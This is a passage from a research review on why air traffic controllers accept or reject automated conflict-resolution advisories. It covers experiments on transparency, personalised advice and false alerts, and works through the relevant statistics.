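The diagram came in two versions. The simpler one, the heading band, covered one speed at a time. The fuller one showed every speed from 200 to 320 knots at once, so the unsafe areas appeared as triangles. The triangles also showed more about the other aircraft; a wider triangle, for example, meant that it was closer.

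Each trainee received two advisories with each display. One was based on the trainee's own earlier solutions to the same conflict and the other on a colleague's different solution.

| | Heading band | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted, of 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Median number of times a trainee inspected the diagram | 37 | 33 |
| Median response time to advisories based on a colleague's solution | 10.2 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

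The trainees accepted 72.2% of advisories with each display, and neither of the other differences was statistically significant. Yet in the questionnaires, they said the triangles made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution and gave a better overview of the options. They also found the triangles more cluttered.

The experiment had only 18 decisions per display, so it could have missed a substantial effect. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance runs from about −29 to +29 percentage points. There may also have been little room to improve understanding, because the trainees generally said they understood the advisories with the heading band too.

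A bigger problem is that the triangles showed which headings and speeds were safe, but not why the aid preferred one safe solution to another, a limitation Westin acknowledges. A trainee who preferred to turn the other aircraft could see that the advisory was safe and still have no reason to change their mind.

The researchers had scripted the advisories from human participants' solutions but told the trainees that the software had generated them. A trainee who reported understanding why the system chose a turn had therefore thought of a plausible reason for a choice the software never made. The ratings measure how well trainees felt they understood the advisories, and that feeling might make people accept a bad advisory as readily as a good one.

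The experiment could not test that possibility because every advisory was safe and the trainees knew it. It also did not show whether the ten rejections were under-use, because the trainees' own solutions may have been equally good.

### Displays that revealed more of the aid's reasoning

A later Delft experiment, reported in *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019), came closer to explaining the advisories themselves. One group saw the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other had to infer them from the display. Both groups could preview an advisory and compare it with their own solution.

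The two groups did not differ significantly in acceptance, workload or frustration. The group that saw the variables received more short-term collision alerts, and neither group made full use of the preview. With 16 participants divided between two displays, this experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, but nothing in its results suggests that more explanation would have helped.

Larger studies have not supported the idea that limited understanding explains under-use either. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the European MAHALO project found no main effect of transparency, even though its fullest display included a table showing what the automation was doing and why. In Toulouse, the experts preferred the black-box display to the two that explained more.

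An experiment with airline pilots suggests that explanations can increase trust without increasing reliance. Sadler and colleagues, as described by Westin, asked pilots to choose an airport for a diverted flight with the help of a recommendation system. Some pilots also saw the estimated probability of a successful diversion, and others saw both the estimate and the reasons behind it. The extra information increased trust but did not make the pilots accept more recommendations.

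### When controllers want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they would want explanations at all. In video interviews lasting two hours or more, the controllers imagined managing a busy sector when an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. They considered this advisory in 11 situations, which included these:

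| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation, of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Getting different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | 4 |
| Doubting whether to trust a new system | 1, plus 2 who wanted it on request |
| Agreeing with the advisory | 0, plus 1 who wanted it on request |

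Five of the eight controllers considered explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system. This suggests that a lack of explanations was not the main reason they rejected advisories, since they would then have wanted explanations most when they doubted the system or disagreed with it. One controller said any explanation would probably meet with scepticism because "distrust inherently introduces bias". Another thought the system might need to give a more detailed explanation to convince them.

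Controllers who disagreed with the advisory mostly said they would reject it. Their reasons included confidence in their own skills, having a better solution, and the length of the radio message they would have to send, which an explanation of the advisory would not change. One controller said they would not usually need to know the reasons for an advisory after rejecting it.

Some controllers thought explanations could change their decisions, especially if the AI had detected something they had missed. They suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft, or a short message they could switch off. Both ideas make sense because a controller with five minutes to resolve a conflict does not want to read an explanation of every proposal. Two controllers said that explanations of unusual or unfamiliar advice mattered more after live work than during it.

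The explanations that the controllers wanted most would have little effect on reliance. All eight wanted help with reports, but on average they ranked reports and communication with supervisors the least important of the 11 goals. They ranked safety highest, although the differences between the rankings were not statistically significant.

Fennedy and colleagues argue that explanations help build trust, particularly when a system is new. The interviews provide only weak support for that, since just one controller wanted an explanation outright when doubting a new system. But the controllers were predicting their own reactions to an imaginary advisory, and nobody observed whether an explanation changed a decision. Only three of the controllers held a rating for area control, which includes en-route traffic.

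### Watching Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) was a more realistic study that used working software instead of an imaginary advisory. Controllers thought aloud while two computer agents, Hawk and Falcon, controlled simulated traffic. The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

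Hawk uses rules to identify every aircraft that might lose separation with the one it is handling, and then to choose the next instruction. It does not plan further ahead, so controllers had to judge from its previous instructions whether it was acting as if it had a plan.

Falcon plans whole flight paths. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon searches for the most efficient path and identifies the other aircraft that conflict with it. It then adds any aircraft that would affect those, and optimises the group's paths together. For example, if an arriving aircraft conflicts with C, and moving C would affect D, Falcon plans the paths of all three together.

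For both agents, the display highlighted the relevant aircraft and listed recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths. The controllers found this information helpful because it let them diagnose faults. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers noted that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would gain just one mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

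The information did not always explain the tools' behaviour. In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when a competent controller would have let it resume its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why. Falcon's display showed complete plans, but they found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One controller said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret".

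Being able to see a fault did not make the controllers more forgiving. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not meet their standards.

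In this study, better understanding justifiably lowered trust because it exposed Hawk's errors. The highlighted aircraft let a controller see that Hawk had wrongly flagged an ordinary situation, when they might otherwise have assumed it had detected a danger they had missed. If Hawk proposed instructions, the same display might lead controllers to reject more of them, and many of those rejections would be correct.

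These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and they rely on selected comments rather than trust ratings. The controllers only watched the agents, so the study does not show which instructions they would have accepted. The study also had no comparison group without the extra information, so the controllers might have lost trust just as quickly from watching the aircraft alone.

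### UK controllers who know where their tools fail

The strongest evidence against a simple link between knowing a tool and using it comes from controllers who know their tools well. For *Trustworthy AI*, researchers observed work in two UK operations rooms and talked to 12 controllers for about an hour each. One controller estimated that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but was careful in certain situations, explaining, "I've been caught out here before".

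The study calls these differences "trust contours". They show where controllers trust a tool more or less, and they change as controllers gain experience. A controller might accept a tool's prediction for two level aircraft without much thought, but check it when one of them is about to climb.

Controllers learn much of what they know about their tools from colleagues. UK controllers work in teams called watches, whose members share shifts and exchange tips about shortcuts and useful functions. Different watches use the same tools differently, so two equally experienced controllers may have learned different habits. Procter and Rouncefield add that controllers use their understanding of how a tool works to recognise unusual cases in which they should check it.

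These controllers know more about their tools than a newcomer does, yet they deliberately limit their reliance. Checking or ignoring a tool where it really is weak is good calibration, so their caution is not necessarily under-use. Their knowledge of the tool also lets them rely on it elsewhere. Procter and Rouncefield point out that current traffic levels would be unmanageable without such tools.

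This evidence is limited because the tools mainly helped controllers detect conflicts, whereas a resolution aid proposes how to resolve them. The researchers also did not measure whether each controller's caution matched the tool's errors. A controller who was once misled by a faulty function might keep avoiding it long after engineers had fixed it, and a watch could pass that habit on to new members. In that case, experience would cause under-use, and up-to-date information could reduce it.

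Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in the strengths and limits of AI agents before they work with them. Such training is better supported than a course designed only to increase trust. *Trustworthy AI* also argues that a tool does not have to be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to rely on it. They can do so only if its errors follow a pattern that people can learn. If an aid fails at random on one advisory in ten, a controller has no reason to trust one proposal more than another.

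### Which forms of the hypothesis survive

Limited understanding alone does not explain why controllers under-use aids. The Maastricht and Swedish controllers relied heavily on unfamiliar software, while the UK controllers limited their use of tools in some situations because they knew them well. Ignorance can cause under-use, but it can also cause over-reliance, so it does not predict whether a controller will use an aid too little or too much.

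Little evidence supports the claim that controllers reject advisories because they cannot see the reasons for them. More informative displays did not significantly increase acceptance in either Delft experiment. Both experiments were small, and neither tested an explanation of why the aid rejected the controller's preferred solution. Such an explanation might still help in the cases Fennedy's controllers described, where the AI has detected something the controller has missed.

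The most plausible version of this claim is a narrower one, that controllers under-use an aid in situations where it works well because they do not know it works well there. The route-choice experiment and the UK observations are consistent with this, although neither measured under-use of a conflict-resolution aid. A direct test would use an aid that is reliable with level flights and unreliable with climbing ones. One group would learn about this difference, a second would see an explanation with each advisory, and a third would get neither. If the narrower claim is right, the first group should accept more advisories for level flights but no more for climbing ones.

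This kind of ignorance could also sustain itself. Westin and colleagues point out that controllers may not trust an aid until they have used it enough, but may not use it until they trust it. A controller who turns B before the advisory appears never finds out whether the aid would have resolved the conflict just as well. Simulator practice could break this cycle if it showed controllers the results of advisories they rejected as well as those they accepted.

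## When the aid's solution differs from the controller's own

Controllers may reject a safe advisory because they would have resolved the conflict differently. In an experiment at Shannon in Ireland, controllers accepted 75% of advisories that repeated their own earlier solutions but only 57% of those that repeated a colleague's, although they believed a computer had produced both. Later attempts to personalise advice have had mixed results.

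### Strategic conformance

Strategic conformance is how closely the aid's way of solving a conflict matches the controller's own. Westin defines it by the automation's behaviour and apparent reasoning, so an aid could reach the controller's preferred solution by a completely different calculation and still count as conformal.

In the conflict between aircraft A and B, suppose the controller would turn B 10 degrees left, which gives 8.0 miles of separation. The aid proposes slowing B by 40 knots, which gives 5.4 miles. Both solutions are safe, but to accept the aid's, the controller has to check an option they were not considering, settle for a narrower margin, and perhaps change their plans for B. They might reasonably refuse even if they fully trust the aid's calculations.

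Accepting unfamiliar advice can also create work afterwards. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from controllers who tried a prototype. If an aid proposed letting two aircraft cross 7 miles apart where that went against local practice, controllers would feel they had to watch the aircraft more closely.

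### How MUFASA disguised controllers' own solutions

Earlier projects had tried to build aids that solve conflicts as people do, but they could not guarantee that an aid's solution would match a particular controller's. The MUFASA project (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation), which also ran the early trial with three retired controllers and two students, avoided this problem by replaying human solutions instead of calculating new ones. Westin's thesis describes the method, which took four weeks:

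1. **Record the solutions.** In the first week, each controller worked sixteen two-minute scenarios without advice. These were four basic scenarios in four versions each. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, plus other traffic to distract from it.
2. **Disguise the scenarios.** The researchers made the versions by rotating the traffic and renaming the entry and exit points. If they rotated the conflict between A and B by 90 degrees clockwise, A would fly south and B would fly east. A 10-degree left turn would put B on a heading of 080 instead of 350, but the distances between the aircraft would stay the same.
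3. **Prepare the advisories.** Over the next two weeks, the researchers compared solutions by the aircraft chosen, the type of instruction and its direction. They prepared eight advisories for each controller from that person's own solutions and eight from colleagues' different solutions.
4. **Present them as the machine's advice.** In the last week, the same controllers worked the scenarios again. An advisory appeared with a beep, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. The researchers told them that it would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way.

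None of the controllers recognised their own solutions. If a controller did not respond within 15 seconds, the advisory lapsed in some runs and the software carried it out in others. This variation made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out.

### What the Shannon controllers accepted

The sixteen participants were twelve working en-route controllers, three trainee controllers near the end of their on-the-job training, and one tower controller. They averaged 2.5 years of experience, far less than the controllers in the Maastricht experiments.

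| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were statistically significant. The thesis describes sixteen runs with advisories for each controller, which would give 256 advisories, but it reports results for 512. Presumably each controller saw every advisory twice, once under each rule for unanswered advisories.

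The controllers rejected 175 advisories, 111 based on colleagues' solutions and 64 based on their own. If they had rejected colleagues' solutions only as often as their own, they would have rejected 47 fewer. By this rough measure, the mismatch with the controller's own solution accounts for about a quarter of all rejections.

Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busier scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suspects that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. That is plausible because the simulation ran at four times normal speed, so a minute of flight passed in 15 seconds.

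Some of the 18-point gap in acceptance could reflect sound judgement about quality rather than personal style. In all four basic scenarios, the geometry favoured some solutions over others. If most controllers chose the better solution, the "different" solutions they later received from colleagues would often have been worse.

The experiment did not compare the rejected advisories with what controllers did instead, so it does not show that they under-used the aid. It also did not measure whether controllers who rejected more advisories trusted the aid less. But the controllers thought both kinds of advice came from the same software, so trust in the source alone cannot explain why they treated the two so differently.

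### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The 64 rejected replays (61 according to TU Delft's project summary) led to a follow-up experiment with 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine trainees. Westin and colleagues considered three explanations for the rejections: that controllers are biased against machines, that the display did not explain the advice well enough, and that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way.

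The five experienced controllers accepted nearly every advisory, whether it supposedly came from a human or from automation, so acceptance rates could not show a bias. On a 100-point scale, however, they rated the supposedly human solutions 6.6 points safer and 19 points more similar to their own, although the two sets of solutions were identical. With so few participants, this is only a hint that a human label makes advice look more familiar.

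The nine trainees tested two displays, and the choice of display made no difference to acceptance. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as at Shannon, but it is only two decisions and was not statistically significant.

To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers resolve the same right-angle conflict four times without advice. How consistent they appeared depended on what the researchers compared:

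| What the controller did consistently | Controllers, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Moved only one aircraft, always the same one | 6 |
| Turned an aircraft in the same direction | 8 (7 right, 1 left) |
| Moved both aircraft | 4 |
| Sent the same aircraft behind the other | 8 |
| Sent whichever aircraft they moved first behind the other, or always in front | 11 (7 behind, 4 in front) |

The last row is weak evidence of consistency. The three inconsistent controllers had split their choices two and two, so three matching choices out of four evidently counted as consistent. Someone choosing by coin toss would pass that test 62.5% of the time, so about nine of 14 controllers would pass by luck. Ten controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one criterion. That is harder to do by chance, although having several criteria makes it easier.

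Controllers' stated preferences also differed from what they did. Seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind B, but when asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none chose that option and four chose the opposite. Designers therefore cannot rely only on stated preferences when programming the aid.

### What inconsistency means for personalised advice

Suppose a controller turns aircraft B left in 85% of cases like this and slows it in the other 15%. If the aid replays one of the controller's past solutions at random, it will match the controller's current choice only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). Even a fairly consistent controller could therefore reject about a quarter of the replays without distrusting the aid.

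That calculation assumes that controllers reject every advisory that differs from their current choice, but the Shannon controllers rejected only 43% of their colleagues' solutions. At that rate, they would have had to change their minds in about 58% of cases to reject 25% of their own solutions (0.25 ÷ 0.43). Some of the colleagues' solutions may have matched what a controller wanted by then, so 58% is probably too high. Still, inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some controllers may have seen a better solution the second time.

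A later analysis in Westin's thesis found that controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not in details such as the exact heading. An aid might therefore work better if it learned that a controller likes to send aircraft behind and calculated the turn itself, rather than copying a recorded turn of 10 degrees. Experienced controllers were slightly more consistent than trainees in choosing between in front and behind, so it should be easier to personalise an aid for them.

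### MAHALO

The MAHALO project tested personalisation and transparency with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), Westin, Borst and colleagues excluded two controllers with faulty data and reported results for the other 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of six scenarios. Four to six weeks later, they received advisories for two of those scenarios. The advice came from one of three sources:

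- **Personal advice** followed patterns in that controller's own solutions. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but six solutions per conflict were too few, so they worked out the patterns themselves.
- **Group advice** came from a network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden.
- **Optimised advice** ignored controllers' habits. Software adjusted its own settings to prevent losses of separation while keeping aircraft close to their routes.

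The display showed either the proposed heading alone, the heading with a solution space diagram, or both plus a written explanation that included the aid's target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in both scenarios. They could accept an advisory as it was, adjust the heading slightly, reverse the turn or change the aircraft's level. The Swedish controllers could also reject it outright.

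| | Italy, scenario A | Italy, scenario B | Sweden, scenario A | Sweden, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the highest agreement | Optimised | No significant difference | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Variation in agreement explained by the type of advice | 34% | – | 53% | 61% |
| Average change controllers made to the separation (personal / group / optimised) | 1.62 / 1.52 / 0.54 miles | No significant difference | 0.70 / 1.45 / 2.02 miles | Largest for optimised |

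The percentages, calculated from the paper's test statistics, exclude general differences between controllers. The percentages are large, so the type of advice clearly mattered, but personal advice did not always produce the best results. In Sweden, controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice in scenario A. In Italy, reported workload rose as advice became less personal in scenario B, but this effect was smaller (17% of the variation), and no two types of advice differed significantly.

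The acceptance results are weaker still. In direct comparisons between types of advice, controllers never accepted personal advice significantly more readily than any other type. The only two significant differences were between optimised and group advice, and they were in opposite directions. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an aid more acceptable, a stronger claim than these results support.

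The personalisation may have failed in the Italian scenario A. With the simplest display, controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than they rated the advice built from their own records. The result therefore does not refute the idea that controllers prefer familiar solutions, but it shows how hard it is to produce advice they recognise as familiar.

The optimised advice also differed between countries. In Italy it came early, about 20 seconds into the scenario, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target of over 10 miles. The Italian controllers may have liked it better because it was better advice.

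Transparency had no overall effect, but in the Italian scenario B its effect depended on the type of advice. As the display showed more, agreement rose for group advice and fell for the other two types. This interaction explained about 17% of the variation in agreement.

### Preferred separation margins

One reason more information could reduce agreement is that it shows controllers the aid's target separation. In the worked conflict, turning B 5 degrees left gives 5.4 miles of separation, and turning it 10 degrees gives 8.0. An aid that minimises detours would propose 5 degrees. A controller who likes a margin of 3 miles above the minimum would also turn B left, but by 10 degrees.

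Westin and colleagues split each country's controllers in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. With the fullest display in the Italian scenario B, the closer half typically left the proposed separation unchanged (a median change of 0 miles), while the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Swedish scenario B, the changes were 1.05 miles for the closer half and 3.24 miles for the other half.

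These are the clearest results from many comparisons. Seven measures, three displays and four scenarios give 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those showed a better response from controllers whose preferences were closer to the advice. The general pattern is believable, though some individual results may be flukes.

A preferred margin is also easier to build into an aid than a whole style of working, because it is a single number. The controllers interviewed by Pérez-Castán and colleagues considered 2 to 5 miles above the minimum appropriate en route, so a margin that is comfortable for one controller could look wasteful to another.

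### Advice modelled on controllers since MAHALO

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and describes a 2024 experiment in which Guleria and colleagues looked for a compromise between personalized and efficient advice. Their software scores each possible solution for similarity to the controller's habits and for efficiency, then adds the two scores using adjustable weights. Suppose the controller's usual turn scores 1.0 for similarity and 0.6 for efficiency, the fastest route scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a turn in between scores 0.8 and 0.9. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.85, so the software proposes the turn in between.

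Controllers in that experiment preferred advice that matched their habits, followed closely by the compromise, and ranked the most efficient advice last. If larger studies confirm this result, an aid could offer compromise solutions to gain some efficiency with little loss of acceptance.

An earlier study by Guleria and colleagues compared two controllers. One accepted another person's solution only if it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions when they seemed more efficient. This fits the Toulouse finding that experts preferred their own solutions more than trainees did, but a sample of two is too small to establish a general rule.

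The same study shows that personalisation needs a lot of data. The researchers recorded more than 570 conflicts to train models of the two controllers, and those models predicted only changes of heading. In 2019, van Rooijen and colleagues showed in *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* that a network could learn the individual habits of twelve people with no experience as controllers. The network predicted the choices of consistent people better, so an inconsistent controller would probably need to supply more data and still get poorer advice.

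Newer aids imitate controllers in general rather than individual controllers. The prototype that Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe follows rules designed to resemble controllers' reasoning. For example, it avoids climb instructions for an aircraft that is due to be descending when the conflict occurs. It also checks that a solution would still work if the controller took 15 or 30 seconds to act on it.

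Controllers tried this prototype at the Malmö control centre in November 2025, and the researchers interviewed nine of them. The published feedback does not include acceptance rates. Controllers said they usually try direct routes, headings or speed changes first, but the prototype could not yet propose headings or speeds. They also considered level changes relatively intrusive, whereas some studies in the 2025 survey found that controllers preferred them. An aid modelled on a single typical controller may therefore suit controllers at one centre and annoy those at another.

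*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) presents an algorithm designed around the way controllers apply operational constraints. It finds a conflict-free route in about 3 milliseconds and avoids unnecessary turns. Zou, Lyu and Borst did not test it with controllers, so it is unknown whether controllers would find its routes more acceptable than those of other software.

### The case against copying the controller

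An aid that copies its user may miss better solutions. It may also repeat the user's mistakes, as Westin and colleagues acknowledge. If a controller habitually turned B right in the worked conflict, leaving only 2.4 miles of separation, the aid would recommend the same turn. To the controller, that recommendation would look like independent support for the mistaken choice.

A safety check could remove that advisory before it appeared. It would not remove solutions that are safe but inefficient, or that cause trouble in the next sector. An aid is most useful as a second opinion when it detects something the controller has missed, which an aid that exactly copies the controller cannot do.

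An aid that copies the controller's own solutions could increase acceptance of good and bad advisories alike, as could a course that only builds trust. Nobody knows whether copying has this effect, because every advisory in the MUFASA experiments was safe. Westin considers it an ethical problem that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

The objection is weaker when nobody can say which solution is best. The optimised advice in MAHALO was optimal only by the measures its designers chose, and the two versions aimed for quite different separations. If two solutions are equally safe and about equally efficient, the aid can propose the one the controller prefers with little loss.

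Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) reach a similar compromise in their guidelines from MAHALO, *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They recommend that an aid first look for the best solution, then adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate and explain any departure from them. They suggest separation distance as a setting to personalise. This is more sensible than copying whole solutions, although the evidence for it comes mainly from comparisons made after the experiment.

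Westin and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the aid closely copies the controller's solutions at first and gradually moves towards better ones as trust grows. That might persuade sceptical controllers to start using the aid. But they would have learned to trust it by watching it repeat their own solutions, which is poor evidence that its different solutions are good. None of the experiments ran long enough to test the idea.

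Advice tailored to one controller's habits could also make it harder for whoever takes over the sector to understand what that controller was doing. Displays of options, such as the solution space diagram, avoid this problem because they show every controller the same safe choices and let each choose the one they prefer.

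## Errors, false alerts and the aid's real competence

Controllers reject some advisories because the solutions are unfamiliar, but also because aids make mistakes. How far they should rely on an aid depends on how often it is wrong and whether they can tell. In experiments, imperfect aids often improved average performance but could leave people worse at handling the conflicts the aids missed. UK instructors graded two AI agents that kept aircraft apart but fell short of the safety standard for beginners, so some doubts about such software are justified.

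### Why half the alerts can be false

Suppose an aid checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are in conflict. It catches 98% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs.

| | Aid gives an alert | Aid gives no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in conflict | 9.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Other pairs | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |
| Total | 19.7 | 980.3 | 1,000 |

Just over half the aid's alerts are false, although it classifies 99% of aircraft pairs correctly. Pairs without a conflict outnumber pairs with one by 99 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among the conflict-free pairs produces about as many alerts as the real conflicts do.

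The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

The share of alerts that are true depends on the share of aircraft pairs in conflict, the share of conflicts the aid catches, and the share of other pairs it wrongly flags. If the last two stayed the same, 9% of alerts would be true when 1 pair in 1,000 was in conflict, and 84% would be true when 50 were. Controllers in two different sectors could therefore form opposite but accurate opinions of the same software.

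Catching every conflict would raise the share of true alerts only from 49.7% to 50.3%. To make 90% of alerts true, designers would have to cut the share of wrongly flagged pairs from 1% to about 0.1%. They could require stronger evidence for each alert, but then the aid would miss some conflicts or catch them later. The choice gets harder the further ahead the aid predicts. A 10-knot error in an aircraft's speed puts its predicted position off by half a mile after 3 minutes and by 3.3 miles after 20.

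A controller should check alerts even if half of them are false. If each check takes 15 seconds, checking 20 alerts takes five minutes and finds about ten conflicts. Ignoring the alerts would be under-use, and turning an aircraft after every alert without checking first would be over-reliance.

A false-alert rate that is tolerable in a warning tool could be unacceptable in an aid that also proposes solutions. If the aid issued an advisory with every alert, about half its advisories would move aircraft that were not in conflict, and controllers would be right to reject them. If controllers had delegated conflict resolution to the aid, it would send those aircraft on needless detours.

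The absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. Only about 1 in 4,900 of the pairs the aid doesn't flag is in conflict. But a controller who stopped looking for conflicts because of that figure would miss 1 conflict in 50.

### One tool with two accuracy figures

US en-route centres use a conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In 2012 its warnings appeared only on the screen of the assistant who works beside the radar controller. The FAA wanted to show them to the radar controller too, but controllers generally believed the probe gave too many false or nuisance alerts. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) tried to establish whether the probe was accurate enough for the radar controller's screen.

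They first looked for a minimum acceptable accuracy in 12 earlier studies of imperfect automation, which contained 34 comparisons between people working with and without an aid. More accurate aids helped more, and the estimated break-even point was 65% accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the estimate is very rough. Only two of the 12 studies found that automation made performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Only one used certified controllers.

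They then applied the standard to FAA tests of the probe. The engineers had shifted the times of flights in recorded traffic from the Washington centre to create conflicts, since controllers resolve most real ones before they happen. About 17,000 pairs of aircraft came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other.

The probe's accuracy was above 72% when it got full credit for correctly giving no alert, and below 39% when it got none. Similarly, the invented aid scores 99% if correct silences count and 49% if they don't. An aid that never gave an alert would also score 99% if correct silences counted, because it would be right about all 990 pairs that were not in conflict.

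Neither extreme is a sensible measure. Controllers don't need help to see that two aircraft 24 miles apart are safe, but they benefit from knowing that two aircraft will pass 6 miles apart. Some alerts that count as false are also useful. In the worked conflict, aircraft A and B will pass 5.4 miles apart after the controller slows B by 40 knots. An alert about them would be false, but many controllers would want to keep watching the pair. Rein and colleagues therefore recommended asking controllers which pairs the tests should include.

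### False alerts in live control rooms

Controllers also receive short-term conflict alerts two or three minutes before a predicted loss of separation. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts in US en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore count as a nuisance, which would overstate the nuisance rate and hide the controller's mistake.

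Frequent false alerts could lead controllers to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar records of 497 alerts. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path and how long this took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

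In one study, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered, respond more slowly or have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This is better evidence about working controllers than any simulator experiment, but Wickens and colleagues had records from only five facilities, and a correlation across five facilities has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Controllers who act before an alert also don't depend on it much, so false alerts are less likely to mislead them. The effect could be stronger with a tool that controllers relied on to find conflicts they had not seen. According to Wickens and colleagues, false alarms do cause people to neglect true ones in health care and in monitoring technical systems.

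Alarm design may also matter. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers a system in West African upper airspace that has more than 11 kinds of alarm and produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months. According to the study, controllers may come to disregard all alarms if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as the others. Controllers would then rely less on functions that work well.

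Even a tool that works correctly takes up attention. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) investigated losses of separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 that occurred even though the detection tool had worked as designed. They used eye tracking and suggest that time spent examining the tool's potential conflicts may leave controllers less time to look for conflicts themselves. They present this as a possible trade-off, not an established cause. If they are right, a controller who sometimes ignores the tool to scan the traffic may be using their time well.

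### Experiments with imperfect aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested an aid that helped experienced controllers deal with conflicts. They simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes, which makes it harder for controllers to predict where aircraft will go. Controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the aid was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without any aid.

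An aid can make controllers worse at detecting the conflicts it misses and still be worth using. Suppose controllers alone detect 85 of 100 conflicts. An aid flags 90 of them, and controllers act on all 90 but notice only half of the remaining 10. They now handle 95 conflicts instead of 85, although their detection rate for the conflicts the aid misses has fallen from 85% to 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on which conflicts the aid misses. If those conflicts leave the least time to react, the three or four extra failures among them could matter more than the 13 or 14 failures the aid prevents among the other 90.

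Misses and false alerts may also have different effects. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect, and there was a marginal tendency for it to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alerts.

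The 2010 version of this research is the one study of certified controllers in the analysis by Rein and colleagues, who give these figures:

| Type of aid | Conflicts caught | Alerts that were true | Improvement over no aid, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses conflicts | 67% | 100% | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Gives false alerts | 100% | 75% | 0.49 (significant) |

The second aid was also more accurate overall (75% against 67%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of error type. Still, the difference makes sense, because a controller can check and dismiss a false alert, whereas nothing draws attention to a conflict the aid has missed.

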